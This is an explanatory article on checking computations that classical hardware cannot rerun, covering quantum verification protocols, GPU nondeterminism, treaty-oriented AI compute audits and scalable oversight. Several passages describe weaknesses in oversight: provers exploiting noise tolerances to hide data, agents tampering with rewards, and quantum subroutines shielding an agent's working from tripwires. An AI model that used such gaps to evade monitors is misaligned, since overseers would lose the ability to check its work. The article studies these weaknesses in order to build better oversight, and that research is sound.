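# Overseeing AI computations that classical hardware cannot reproduce or check

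## Checking a computation, and what changes when it is quantum

Verifiable computation, a branch of computer science, studies how someone with a weak computer can establish that a stronger, untrusted machine gave the right answer. Its everyday use is in cloud computing, where customers rent machines they cannot see inside. It also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because auditors check AI systems largely by rerunning them and reading records of what they did. Both methods become difficult if part of an AI system runs on a quantum computer, which stores and processes information in quantum states. Today's frontier AI systems run entirely on conventional chips, which this field calls classical hardware, so the AI application is still prospective. However, researchers have been developing the theory of checking quantum computers since about 2004, and several of its theorems date from 2026.

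The most familiar check is to run the computation again on another machine and compare the outputs. Walfish and Blumberg point out in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them*, a survey of ways to check cloud providers, that this assumes the two machines fail independently, which is doubtful when a provider's machines all have the same hardware and software. Rerunning only a random sample of jobs takes less computation and works when errors are common. But if one output in a thousand is wrong, an auditor who reruns a hundred has only about a one-in-ten chance of finding an error. Auditors can also rely on special hardware that certifies the software it runs, but they then have to assume that the hardware works correctly.

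Another option is to read a complete log of the computation, with the value on every wire of the circuit. This would show whether the computation was done correctly, but Walfish and Blumberg note that going through the whole log takes as much work as executing the program. Some answers can be checked without examining the computation, because they come with their own evidence, which computer scientists call a certificate. For example, anyone can confirm with one multiplication that 549,755,813,701 is the product of 712,321 and 771,781, whatever method found the two factors.

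For a large quantum computation, the certificate is the only one of these checks that still works fully, and only for problems that have one, such as factoring. A classical computer generally cannot rerun the computation, in full or as a spot check, and recording every quantum step would ruin it. A second quantum computer can repeat the run, but the auditor then has two untrusted machines instead of one.

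### Qubits, measurement and copying

An ordinary bit is 0 or 1. The state of a quantum bit, or qubit, consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex (involving i, the square root of −1), and the squares of their sizes add up to 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, each with a probability equal to the squared size of its amplitude. The textbook *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) gives the example of a qubit with amplitude (1 + 2i)/3 for 0 and −2/3 for 1. Measuring it gives 0 with probability 5/9 and 1 with probability 4/9. Afterwards the qubit holds only the measured value, and the original amplitudes are lost.

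Gates are the elementary steps of a quantum program. Each gate changes the amplitudes by a fixed linear rule and usually acts on one or two qubits. The Hadamard gate, a common one, shows that amplitudes contain information that measurement probabilities don't. A "plus" state has amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2 for 0 and 1, and a "minus" state has 1/√2 and −1/√2. Measuring either state directly gives 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so direct measurement can't distinguish them. But after a Hadamard gate, plus always gives 0 and minus always gives 1, because the amplitudes for the other outcome cancel. Quantum algorithms work by arranging this kind of cancellation among very many amplitudes at once.

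For the same reason, an auditor can't usefully log the computation's progress by measuring the qubits halfway through. The resulting 0s and 1s look the same for the plus and minus states. Worse, the measurement destroys the amplitudes that the later gates would have acted on.

The auditor cannot copy an unknown quantum state from a running machine and measure the copy, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying unknown states. Suppose a device copies 0 and 1 correctly, turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Because quantum operations are linear, the device must turn the plus state into a pair with amplitude 1/√2 on 00, 1/√2 on 11 and zero on 01 and 10. Two plus states would have amplitude 1/2 on all four, so the device has not copied the plus state. Someone who knows the recipe for a state can still prepare it again as often as they like.

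### The cost of rerunning on a classical computer

Two qubits have four amplitudes, for 00, 01, 10 and 11. Three qubits have eight, and N qubits have 2^N. The straightforward way to simulate a quantum computer is to store all the amplitudes and update them gate by gate. At standard precision an amplitude takes 16 bytes, so N qubits need 2^(N+4) bytes, and each additional qubit doubles the memory required. Thirty qubits need 16 GiB, which fits in a good laptop. Fifty qubits need 16,384 TiB, about a million times as much.

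De Raedt, Kraus and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Quantum Computer Simulation of 50 Qubits on Europe's First Exascale Supercomputer*, carried out the 50-qubit case on JUPITER, a machine in Jülich, Germany. The 16,384 processor units they could use had 2,048 TiB of usable memory, an eighth of the requirement, so they stored each amplitude in 2 bytes instead of 16. This adds computing time and, in general, loses some precision. The arithmetic grows in proportion to the memory, because a gate usually changes every amplitude.

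Classical hardware can still simulate some large quantum circuits, such as those with few entangling gates. These gates tie qubits together so that they no longer have separate states. De Raedt and colleagues describe a method that cuts such circuits into independent pieces and has handled up to 64 qubits with modest resources. Another method trades memory for time by adding up the contributions of every path through the computation one by one, which needs little storage but exponentially many steps. An auditor should therefore check whether a particular job has a shortcut before giving up on rerunning it. For quantum circuits in general, every known classical method takes exponential time or memory. Computer scientists suspect that this is unavoidable but have not proved it.

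Complexity theorists use the class BQP (bounded-error quantum polynomial time) to describe what a large, reliable quantum computer could do in reasonable time. BQP contains the yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every input. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The 1/3 is a convention, because repeating the computation and taking the majority answer makes the error shrink exponentially with the number of runs.

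### Interactive proofs

If an answer has no certificate, a verifier can still question the machine that produced it, using an interactive proof. The *prover* is the untrusted machine that performs the computation and answers questions about it. The *verifier* is the weaker, trusted party that chooses questions partly at random, then accepts or rejects the claim. *Completeness* is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover. *Soundness error* is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false claim accepted. The MIT lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) require completeness of at least 2/3 and soundness error of at most 1/3, and describe these thresholds as arbitrary because repetition improves both.

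Questions can replace a written proof. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an example in *The Aaronson $25.00 Prize*, a 2007 blog post. A prover claims that two networks of dots and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it picked. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled network contains no trace of the choice and the prover can only guess. A prover that keeps answering correctly therefore convinces the verifier, but the verifier has nothing to show a third party.

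Much of the theory is built on the sum-check protocol, which can be worked through by hand in a small example. The prover must add up f(x, y) = x + y over the four cases where x and y are each 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 7, so only the remainder after division by 7 is kept. The correct sum is 0 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, but suppose a dishonest prover claims it is 5.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 2x + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4 and would expose the claim. The prover sends 3x + 1 instead. Its values are 1 and 4, which add up to 5, and the check passes.
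2. The verifier draws a random number from 0 to 6, say 5, and substitutes it for x. The prover's formula gives 16, which is 2 modulo 7. So the prover now has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) is 2, when in fact it is 4.
3. The verifier asks for f(5, y) as a formula in y. The truth is y + 5. The prover sends 6y + 5, with values 5 and 4, which add up to 9, or 2 modulo 7. This check passes too.
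4. The verifier draws another random number, say 3. The prover's formula gives 23, which is 2. The verifier works out f(5, 3) independently and gets 8, which is 1. The values disagree, and the verifier rejects.

The false claim goes undetected only if a random draw lands on a number where the false formula and the true one agree. Two different formulas of this simple kind agree on at most one of the seven numbers. The prover therefore has a 1/7 chance of escaping at the first draw and, if that fails, a 1/7 chance at the second, for a total of 13/49, or about 27 per cent. The general bound in the MIT notes is the number of variables times the highest power of any one variable, divided by the size of the number system. Here that bound is 2/7, which is slightly higher.

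An honest prover passes every time, so the verifier can repeat the exchange with fresh random numbers and reject at the first failure. Five repetitions cut the soundness error to about 1 in 760, and ten to under two in a million. Replacing 7 with a 128-bit prime makes the error negligible in a single run.

The sum-check saves the verifier no work when the sum has only four terms. With 50 variables, the sum has 2^50 terms, as many as a 50-qubit machine has amplitudes, but the verifier still needs only 50 short rounds and one evaluation of f. In 1992 Adi Shamir used the sum-check to show that a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a classical verifier of the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. This includes every problem in BQP, because the path-by-path method simulates a quantum computation within that much memory.

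So in principle this protocol can check every quantum answer in BQP. But as Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*, the honest prover needs far more power than a quantum computer has, because the protocol turns the computation into an exponentially large sum of amplitudes. Checking an actual machine requires a protocol with an *efficient honest prover*, one that needs little more power to convince the verifier than to do the computation itself.

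Protocols also differ in which dishonest provers they can withstand. The sum-check has *unconditional soundness*, which means its error bound holds against a prover with unlimited computing power. *Computational soundness* holds only if the prover cannot solve some problem that cryptographers assume to be hard.

The most important hard problem for checking quantum computers is learning with errors, or LWE. It asks for the secret numbers behind a set of linear equations that are each slightly wrong. Suppose the secret numbers are a = 3 and b = 5, and we work modulo 17. School algebra can recover them from the exact equations 2a + 7b = 7 and 4a + b = 0. But if the right-hand sides are each off by one, at 8 and 16, the same algebra gives the wrong answer, a = 4 and b = 0. A problem this small can still be solved by trying every possibility. With hundreds of unknowns that is infeasible, and nobody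 has published an efficient method for either a classical or a quantum computer. The hardness of LWE remains an assumption, and a check based on it is only as reliable as that assumption.

An *oracle* is a black box that all the parties can query without seeing how it works. Theorists add oracles to their models to find out which arguments depend on seeing inside a computation. The last step of the sum-check does, because the verifier had to evaluate f at 5 and 3, and a black box that accepts only 0s and 1s can't be evaluated at those values.

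### Gottesman's question

At a conference in February 2004, Daniel Gottesman asked whether a quantum computer can convince a classical sceptic that its result is correct. In the terms used above, the question is whether every problem in BQP has an interactive proof with a classical polynomial-time verifier and a prover no more powerful than a quantum computer. Aaronson, who credits Gottesman with the question, offered $25 of his own money for a proof that the answer is yes, and another $25 for an oracle relative to which the answer is no.

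Whether a verifier can check a quantum computation depends on what it has to work with. *Classical Verification of Quantum Computation Beyond the Polynomial Hierarchy* (Mantri, 2026) reviews the cases. A verifier can do it with a small trusted quantum device that prepares or measures a few qubits at a time. A purely classical verifier can do it by questioning two machines that share entangled qubits but cannot communicate with each other. With a single machine, a classical verifier can do it under a cryptographic assumption: *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) gives a protocol that is sound as long as quantum computers cannot solve LWE. Without the device, the second machine or the assumption, no protocol with an efficient honest prover is known for all of BQP, although some particular problems have one. *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Bouland, Huang and colleagues,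 2026) supplies the kind of oracle Aaronson had asked for, so any such protocol would have to use a technique that fails when the parties share an arbitrary black box.

### Where this meets AI oversight

Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker overseer (a person or a smaller AI model) can judge work that it could not do or fully check itself. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of people who must reward a model for writing good code but cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run.

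An interactive proof has two parties, a strong machine that nobody has reason to trust and a weak judge who has to rule on its output. AI oversight has the same structure, and researchers have openly borrowed the theory. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) requires an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the computation under review. With classical AI, the obstacle is usually cost or lack of skill, whereas reproducing a large quantum computation on classical hardware would take the exponential resources calculated above. This makes quantum verification an unusually clean test of whether that requirement can be met.

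Methods for checking a computation fit AI oversight best when the overseer knows exactly what the machine was supposed to compute. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which designs interactive proofs with efficient provers for AI oversight, assumes that the verifier has access to the computation but is too weak to carry it out. This holds for someone checking a quantum computer, who has the full list of gates, but not for someone checking an AI system's research proposal. The paper leaves for future work the tasks that people cannot specify.

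An overseer can stop an AI model running on classical chips, restore it to an earlier point and question it again. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) builds a proof system on that ability. The technique does not work on a quantum prover without changes, because the overseer can restart the prover from the beginning but, under the no-cloning theorem, cannot save a copy of its unknown state halfway through.

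## Which AI computations could not be rerun

As of December 2026, the leading AI models run on digital accelerators, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips from Google and Amazon. No major laboratory has announced running any part of a frontier model on a quantum processor. An overseer can therefore rerun a current AI computation if it has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the input and a record of how the operator ran the job. Operators keep the weights and their customers' data secret, so recent proposals try to arrange reruns that don't reveal them.

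### How an auditor would rerun an AI workload

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a July 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a detailed design for the hardest case, in which two rival states have agreed limits on AI but don't trust each other's chips. The state that owns the data centre is the prover, and its rival is the verifier. Simple devices record all traffic as it happens, and the verifier later checks a random sample of it.

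The records rely on hashes. A hash is a short string computed from data, and nobody can feasibly find other data that gives the same string. Once the verifier has the hash, the prover can keep the data secret but can't change it without the verifier noticing. Cryptographers call this a commitment.

| Step | What happens | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Network taps copy all traffic into and out of a group of servers | The traffic is classical, because a tap cannot copy unknown qubits |
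| Commitment | The taps send the verifier a hash of each batch of traffic, and the prover stores the traffic itself | Inputs and outputs are ordinary bits |
| Sampling | The verifier picks hashes at random, and the prover brings the matching traffic and run settings into a sealed environment | Some way exists to check each sampled job |
| Re-execution | Each party's computers run the declared model on the recorded input | **The computation is classical and reproducible** |
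| Comparison | The computers compare the new output with the recorded one | **Each input has one correct output** |
| Screening | Software searches the recorded text for forbidden uses, and a verdict leaves only if the computers agree | The text is readable |

The sealed environment contains at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. A party that has no trusted fast machine can give the heavy work to an untrusted one, as long as it sends only the inputs, because a machine that hasn't received the claimed output can't fake a match. If the rerun gives a different result, the prover may have declared false settings or a false job, but the equipment may also have failed, so a mismatch starts an investigation.

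Random sampling reduces the number of records that need checking. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With one false record in a thousand, 3,000 checks find one 95 per cent of the time, however many jobs the data centre has run. Sampling works well against a prover that would have to cheat many times and would lose too much if caught once. It gives little protection when a single false answer would do the damage, which might be true of an important result from a quantum computer.

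Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed environment with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a verifier check that a computation is correct without seeing its data. These proofs are still slow. One system took 803 seconds on a GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also require an exactly specified classical computation, so they don't remove the assumption in the re-execution row.

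*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar scheme, but its sealed environment is a neutral data centre that both states build and inspect. The prover sends its encrypted data there, and the verifier's secret tests run on the real data without either side seeing the other's material. To check how a developer trained a model, the verifier uses a transcript containing the training data, the settings and saved versions of the weights. It can start from a saved version and repeat one stretch of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original training.

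Harack and colleagues' scheme works only for rules that software can test on digital objects. They also doubt that it could, on its own, cover AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because those tools can carry data in and out. If training included a quantum step, the transcript could include the bits that went in and came out, but no saved quantum state from which a verifier could resume.

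### Rounding differences on GPUs

Rerunning a model on ordinary GPUs often gives slightly different numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

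The differences usually start out tiny. *Signed but Steerable*, a 2026 study of embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text), found that changing how many texts were processed together shifted these values by about one ten-millionth at 32-bit precision and one ten-thousandth at 16-bit precision on a GPU. In one compressed 8-bit format, the shift reached 0.03. In a language model, a small shift can change one token, and the rest of the output then diverges. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this effect especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering.

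*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a large Qwen model, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different texts. Thinking Machines traced most of the variation to the way servers process requests in batches, because the batch size affects how the GPU groups its additions. A common explanation had been that a GPU's many processors finish in an unpredictable order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which customers can't see, so the result looks random to them.

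An auditor can allow for these differences by setting a tolerance. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so Karvonen and colleagues have the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. More than 98 per cent of tokens then match. Where they differ, the verifier calculates how far the provider's token scored below its own choice. It averages this over many tokens and compares the result with the range from honest runs on trusted hardware. Within 300 tokens, the method can detect almost perfectly whether the provider has secretly compressed the model to 4-bit numbers.

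The tolerance makes verification less reliable. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two types of GPU, the acceptable range widened, and for one model a small change in the randomness setting became harder to detect. A dishonest prover can also exploit whatever the verifier accepts as noise, and Harack and colleagues give the example of hiding data in the last digits of the outputs.

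For most GPU workloads, though, an auditor doesn't need a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results by fixing five things: the GPU model, the exact weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Different GPUs of the same model gave the same outputs. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the GPU's rounding, and it matched all 71 million intermediate values in one test. Rerunning 3,200 requests a day to a model with 100 billion active parameters would take about three server processors, or at least thirty if they also had to imitate the rounding.

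The exceptions include some code for compressed integer weights, which adds numbers in an unpredictable order. Some training code, which the experiments didn't cover, does the same. Developers can replace such code with deterministic versions, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already favour these for training. GPU variation is therefore mainly a record-keeping problem, and operators who want checkable results can usually produce them.

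### Analog chips and mortal computation

Two GPUs of the same model produce the same results because digital circuits turn slightly different voltages into the same 0s and 1s. Analog chips compute with the physical quantities themselves. In one common design, each weight is the electrical conductance of a component and each input is a voltage. The current through the component is the product of the two, and the currents add up where the wires meet. Photonic chips do similar arithmetic with light. These designs could save a lot of energy, but no two chips are exactly alike, and each changes with heat and age. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate networks of nerve cells, have this problem only if they are analog, and many are digital.

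Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, suggested in 2022 that engineers could accept these differences. A learning procedure could fit the weights to the quirks of one particular chip, even if no one knew what they were. The same weights would work badly on another chip, so the trained system would be lost when its chip failed. Hinton called this *mortal computation*, in contrast to ordinary software, which can outlast any machine it runs on. Another chip could still learn to imitate the first one's outputs, a process called distillation.

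A distilled copy is a poor substitute for a rerun because it may agree with the original on ordinary inputs but differ on the rare ones that matter most. An auditor could run the original chip again to see whether its answers are stable, but a chip that someone has tampered with can give the same wrong answer twice. The auditor could set a tolerance from honest runs, as with GPUs. That tolerance would have to cover the chip's noise and drift, and a wider tolerance makes cheating harder to detect.

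Analog and quantum machines are hard to rerun for nearly opposite reasons. An auditor doesn't know exactly what function an analog chip computes, but the chip follows classical physics, so engineers can measure it and build a digital model as accurate as their measurements. They can also save an approximate copy of its state partway through a job. With a quantum computer, the auditor may know the function exactly but generally can't simulate the machine or save its state.

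This difference determines which checks work on analog hardware. Certificates work because they don't depend on the machine that found the answer. Having people or other AI systems judge the output also works. An interactive proof such as the sum-check works if the claim is about an exact mathematical function, but not if it is about what a particular chip computes. The protocols designed for quantum computers don't work, because they test the behaviour of qubits, which analog chips don't have.

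### Where a quantum computer could enter an AI system

The most likely arrangement is a classical AI system that calls a quantum computer for specific tasks. An overseer could log each call's inputs and outputs, then rerun the classical computation using the logged outputs in place of the quantum calls. Only the quantum calls would remain unchecked, and how serious that is depends on the task.

In optimisation, the quantum computer looks for a good schedule or design. The overseer can usually tell how good the answer is, but not whether a better one exists. In simulation, the answer might be the energy of a molecule, which generally comes without a proof that the overseer could check.

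Sampling is harder to check by comparing runs, because two correct runs are supposed to give different outputs. A shared seed works for language models but not here, since the randomness comes from measuring the qubits. The overseer has to judge the distribution from many samples. *Verifiable Sampling for Delegated Generative Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) deals with this problem for customers who send sampling jobs to a quantum provider.

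A quantum computer could also learn from quantum data, such as states produced by a physics experiment. In that case the overseer can't even keep a copy of the training data.

It is still uncertain how much AI developers would gain from any of this. The proofs of advantage are strongest for quantum data. *Quantum Graph Neural Networks*, a November 2026 survey of learning on networks of connected items, calls this the most defensible case for a quantum advantage. According to the survey, the advantage is rigorously proven when the learner has quantum memory, meaning it can store quantum states and process them together instead of measuring each one as it arrives.

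The survey also describes generative models by Huang and colleagues that ran on a 68-qubit superconducting processor. An ordinary computer can train these models efficiently, but producing outputs from them requires a quantum computer. An auditor using only an ordinary computer could therefore repeat the training but not reproduce the deployed model's outputs.

Other recent work makes broader claims. *Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (2026) reports an advantage on small, error-prone quantum computers, and *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) argues for an advantage in processing large sets of ordinary data. The second claim matters more for mainstream AI, which learns almost entirely from ordinary data.

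However, *Quantum Graph Neural Networks* finds no known advantage for graph neural networks on classical graph data. A model can also be hard to simulate but not useful if it fails to learn the patterns in real data. *Limits of quantum generative models with classical sampling hardness* (2025) focuses on this problem. For learning how quantum systems change over time, the survey identifies the main obstacle as classical surrogates, which are ordinary models that learn to imitate a quantum one. A good surrogate would remove much of the reason for using the quantum computer and give the overseer a model to rerun.

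The best-supported advantages therefore involve specialised tasks, and the experiments used tens of qubits. None comes close to training or running a large language model. Quantum computers have also outperformed supercomputers at artificial sampling tasks, but those tasks don't involve learning.

### Does quantum computing matter for alignment research?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers intend. Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, argued that quantum computing would make little difference to it. They reduced quantum computing to three rules of thumb:

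- **Speedup:** quantum computers are at most exponentially faster than classical ones, and often only quadratically faster. A quadratic speedup turns a search of a million steps into one of about a thousand.
- **Obfuscation:** nobody can efficiently read the state of a quantum computer while it is running.
- **Isolation:** a quantum computer can't interact with the outside world without its state becoming at least partly classical.

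They argued mainly that alignment research still lacked a precise statement of its central problem. Quantum computing had so far produced faster solutions to already well-defined problems, and they knew of no case where it had supplied the definition.

Sevilla and Moreno also distinguished incentive design, which tries to build an agent with safe goals, from active oversight, which monitors an agent and intervenes if necessary. Hardware doesn't affect whether a goal is safe, so researchers working on incentives can imagine a classical agent that does the same thing more slowly, perhaps exponentially so. Sevilla and Moreno argued that a design isn't safe if it depends on the agent never getting exponentially more computing power.

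They expected any exceptions to come from active oversight, and discussed four. One was the tripwire, an alarm that goes off when an agent tries to tamper with its reward. A tripwire that reads the agent's internal state may not work on a quantum subroutine. Quantum hardware also gives a misbehaving agent an excuse for hiding its working. A classical agent that encrypts its working for no obvious reason looks suspicious, but a quantum agent might have put the same information into a superposition just to gain speed.

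Two more exceptions depended on the overseer having a quantum computer and the agent not having one. The overseer could then generate rewards that the agent couldn't predict, or run checks that would take the agent exponentially long. The fourth was to detect an agent's contact with the outside world from the collapse of its quantum state. They thought this probably wouldn't work, because the overseer's own measurement would also cause a collapse.

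Sevilla and Moreno's point about defining the problem still looks right, since recent results in quantum machine learning are about speed, data and sampling. Their description of the field is more out of date. They gave the exceptions low priority because most alignment work in 2019 was about incentives, but active oversight now has substantial research programmes, including UK AISI's work on scalable oversight and the MIRI and Oxford designs for checking AI hardware. They also compared ignoring quantum hardware with ignoring whether an agent runs on GPUs or serial processors. That may be reasonable when designing goals, but an auditor needs to know the chip model and even the batch size to repeat a GPU computation exactly.

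Their worry about excuses has proved justified. GPU operators could similarly blame rounding differences for mismatched outputs, and Cankaya's five records largely remove that excuse. No record can do the same for a quantum state in the middle of a computation. A protocol such as Mahadev's can still check the final answer in some cases, but this doesn't help a tripwire that has to catch misbehaviour before the computation ends.

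Sevilla and Moreno left open whether it was realistic to assume that the overseer would have the better hardware. A regulator with only classical computers could easily have to check a large AI company that owns a quantum computer.

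## Sorting results by the kind of check they allow

If an auditor can't rerun a quantum job, the available checks depend largely on what kind of output the machine returned. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (Menssen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the possible checks into four classes. The plan is for computers that use single atoms as qubits, but the classes apply to any quantum hardware.

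### The four classes of check

*Public checks* are the most convenient. A classical computer can quickly test the answer using only the question and the answer. Answers that come with a certificate, such as factorisations, allow this kind of check.

*Secret-based checks* are also quick and classical, but the verifier has to keep a secret from the prover. The verifier draws a random string, uses it to construct a question, sends only the question, and then uses the string to judge the answer. A prover that worked out the secret could fake the answer, and one early scheme largely failed because researchers found classical methods that defeat it. A more recent scheme has produced certified random numbers on a trapped-ion quantum computer. These schemes test the machine on a question the verifier made up. To check a computation somebody wants done, the verifier has to build its secret into the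 exchange about that computation, as Mahadev's protocol does.

*Quantum checks* use another quantum device. If the correct output is nearly the same on every run, the auditor can run the circuit on a different quantum computer or compare the output with a laboratory experiment. Agreement is weak evidence if both devices have the same systematic error, so Menssen and colleagues suggest comparing them on many inputs. Some answers have an ordinary written certificate that requires a quantum computer to check. *Group Order is in QCMA* (2025) puts counting the elements of a finite group in this category.

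*Brute-force checks* rely on exponentially expensive classical simulation, so experimenters who use them have to check small cases and extrapolate to large ones.

All four classes require a precise statement of the task. Menssen and colleagues warn that this gets harder when a quantum subroutine is part of a larger workflow that may include AI models, because the subroutine's effect on the overall result is difficult to measure. An overseer who logs the quantum calls can still classify the output of each one separately.

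### Yes-or-no answers, samples and physical quantities

A bare yes or no contains nothing to test, and sometimes only one of the two answers has a certificate. In Simon's problem, for example, a function on bit strings either gives every input a different output or repeats its outputs in a hidden regular pattern. Two inputs with the same output prove that it repeats. Aaronson (2021) points out in *Open Problems Related to Quantum Query Complexity* that it is much harder to prove that the function never repeats. A prover with unlimited computing power could convince a classical verifier of this, but a quantum computer doesn't seem able to carry out that prover's strategy.

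If an answer has no certificate, the auditor needs a quantum check or, with only classical computers, a general protocol such as Mahadev's.

Samples need a statistical check. In 2019, Google drew 53-bit strings from a random quantum circuit and scored them using the linear cross-entropy benchmark. A classical computer calculates how likely the ideal circuit was to produce each observed string, averages these probabilities and multiplies by 2^53. Random guessing scores about 1 and a perfect quantum computer about 2. Google scored about 1.002, and it takes millions of samples to distinguish that from guessing. This is a brute-force check, because calculating the probabilities takes exponential time. Menssen and colleagues add that the available benchmarks are vulnerable to classical programs that score well without doing the sampling. *The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai,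 Khurana and Raizes, 2026) now gives an efficient secret-based protocol for checking samples that assumes only the hardness of LWE.

Auditors usually choose a quantum check for an estimated physical quantity. Menssen and colleagues give the example of a molecule's spectrum, which an auditor may be able to check only by measuring the real molecule, and that can be difficult too. The prover must also state its claimed precision, since almost any estimate is correct if the tolerance is wide enough. An auditor with a small trusted quantum device, or access to two separated machines, has more options.

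### Trained models

If the output is a trained model, one claim the prover might make is that the model reaches a certain accuracy. The auditor can test this on held-out data, meaning examples the prover hasn't seen. About 18,400 random examples are enough to estimate the accuracy to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence, whatever hardware trained the model. The estimate applies only to data like the test data, and a model that passes may still fail badly on rare inputs.

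The prover might instead claim to have found the best model of its type. A held-out test can't establish this, because a good score doesn't rule out a better model. The exception is when the auditor already knows that a perfect model exists, because a near-perfect score then confirms the claim.

*Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) gives a way to check the stronger claim for a few problems. The simplest is learning a parity rule, which predicts a label from whether certain positions in a bit string contain an odd or even number of 1s. There are 2^n such rules for n-bit strings. When the labels are noisy, finding the best one appears to be hard for classical computers, but a quantum computer with suitable quantum training data can do it efficiently.

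Suppose the best rule is right 80 per cent of the time, the second-best is right 70 per cent of the time, and the rest do no better than chance. A dishonest prover could submit the second-best rule, and a held-out test would confirm its 70 per cent accuracy without revealing that a better rule exists. Caro and colleagues therefore make the prover list every rule whose predictions are noticeably correlated with the labels. The verifier estimates each correlation from its own classical data. The correlation is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the two rules have correlations of 0.6 and 0.4. Their squares, 0.36 and 0.16, add up to 0.52. If the verifier knows in advance that the total should be about 0.52, it will reject a list that contains only the second-best rule, because that list's total is 0.16.

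This check works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but it requires a lot of prior knowledge. The inputs must be uniformly random, only a few rules can matter, and the verifier must know the total to within a narrow range. Caro and colleagues showed that relaxing these conditions much would make the verifier considerably less efficient. Ordinary machine-learning data rarely comes with such guarantees. *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning Advantages with Noises* (2024) extends the checking of parity rules to noisy quantum computers, using one round of communication.

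Quantum training data adds another difficulty, because a prover can do the right computation on the wrong data. Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024) analysed this in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, using problems such as deciding whether a source emits one definite quantum state or only noise. A machine that can measure two copies together needs a fixed number of copies, however many qubits each one has. A verifier that measures copies one at a time needs a number that grows with the square root of 2^N for N qubits, which is on the order of 33 million copies at 50 qubits.

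Exchanging classical messages with an untrusted prover doesn't reduce the number of copies the verifier needs. A dishonest prover can pretend its data is noise without having any data, so the verifier has to detect the lie from its own copies. If the verifier can send quantum states to the prover, a suitable protocol brings the number back down to a fixed one. *Covert Quantum Learning* (Anand, Caro and colleagues, 2025) also achieves verifiable learning from untrusted remote quantum data without cryptographic assumptions, but only against adversaries with restricted physical abilities.

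Other researchers check narrower properties of a model or its training. *Efficient and Practical Black-Box Verification of Quantum Metric Learning Algorithms* (2026) deals with circuits that turn examples from different categories into quantum states as easy to tell apart as possible. The verifier makes simple measurements on the states and doesn't need to know the circuit. The protocol in *Verifiable Sampling for Delegated Generative Quantum Machine Learning* checks each training step. It limits how far corrupted runs can shift the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, tightly enough to guarantee that the training converges.

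### What one machine can prove without assumptions

For a few problems, a classical verifier can check a single quantum computer using a protocol that has both an efficient honest prover and unconditional soundness. Mantri lists five groups of such problems, with n standing for the size of the input:

| Problem | Messages | What the verifier does |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring, and other problems whose certificates a quantum computer can find | 1 | Tests the certificate |
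| Order of a solvable group | 3, or 2 if the prime factors are known | Hides a random bit that the prover can find only if its claim is true |
| Circuits with two basis changes | 1 | Samples computational paths to the claimed output |
| Recursive Fourier sampling | Polynomial in n | Tests the prover's claimed secrets at random points |
| Mantri's variant of recursive Fourier sampling | At most (log n)/4 | Tests the claimed secrets and the data they point to |

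A group is a set of reversible operations that can be combined, and its order is the number of operations in it. The twelve ways of moving a clock's hour hand by whole hours form a group of order 12. A solvable group is one that can be built up in simple layers. *Interactive Proofs with Polynomial-Time Quantum Prover* (Le Gall, Morimae and colleagues, 2018) describes how to check the order of a solvable group layer by layer. On the clock, a six-hour move generates a group of two operations. Adding a three-hour move doubles it to four, and adding a one-hour move triples it to twelve.

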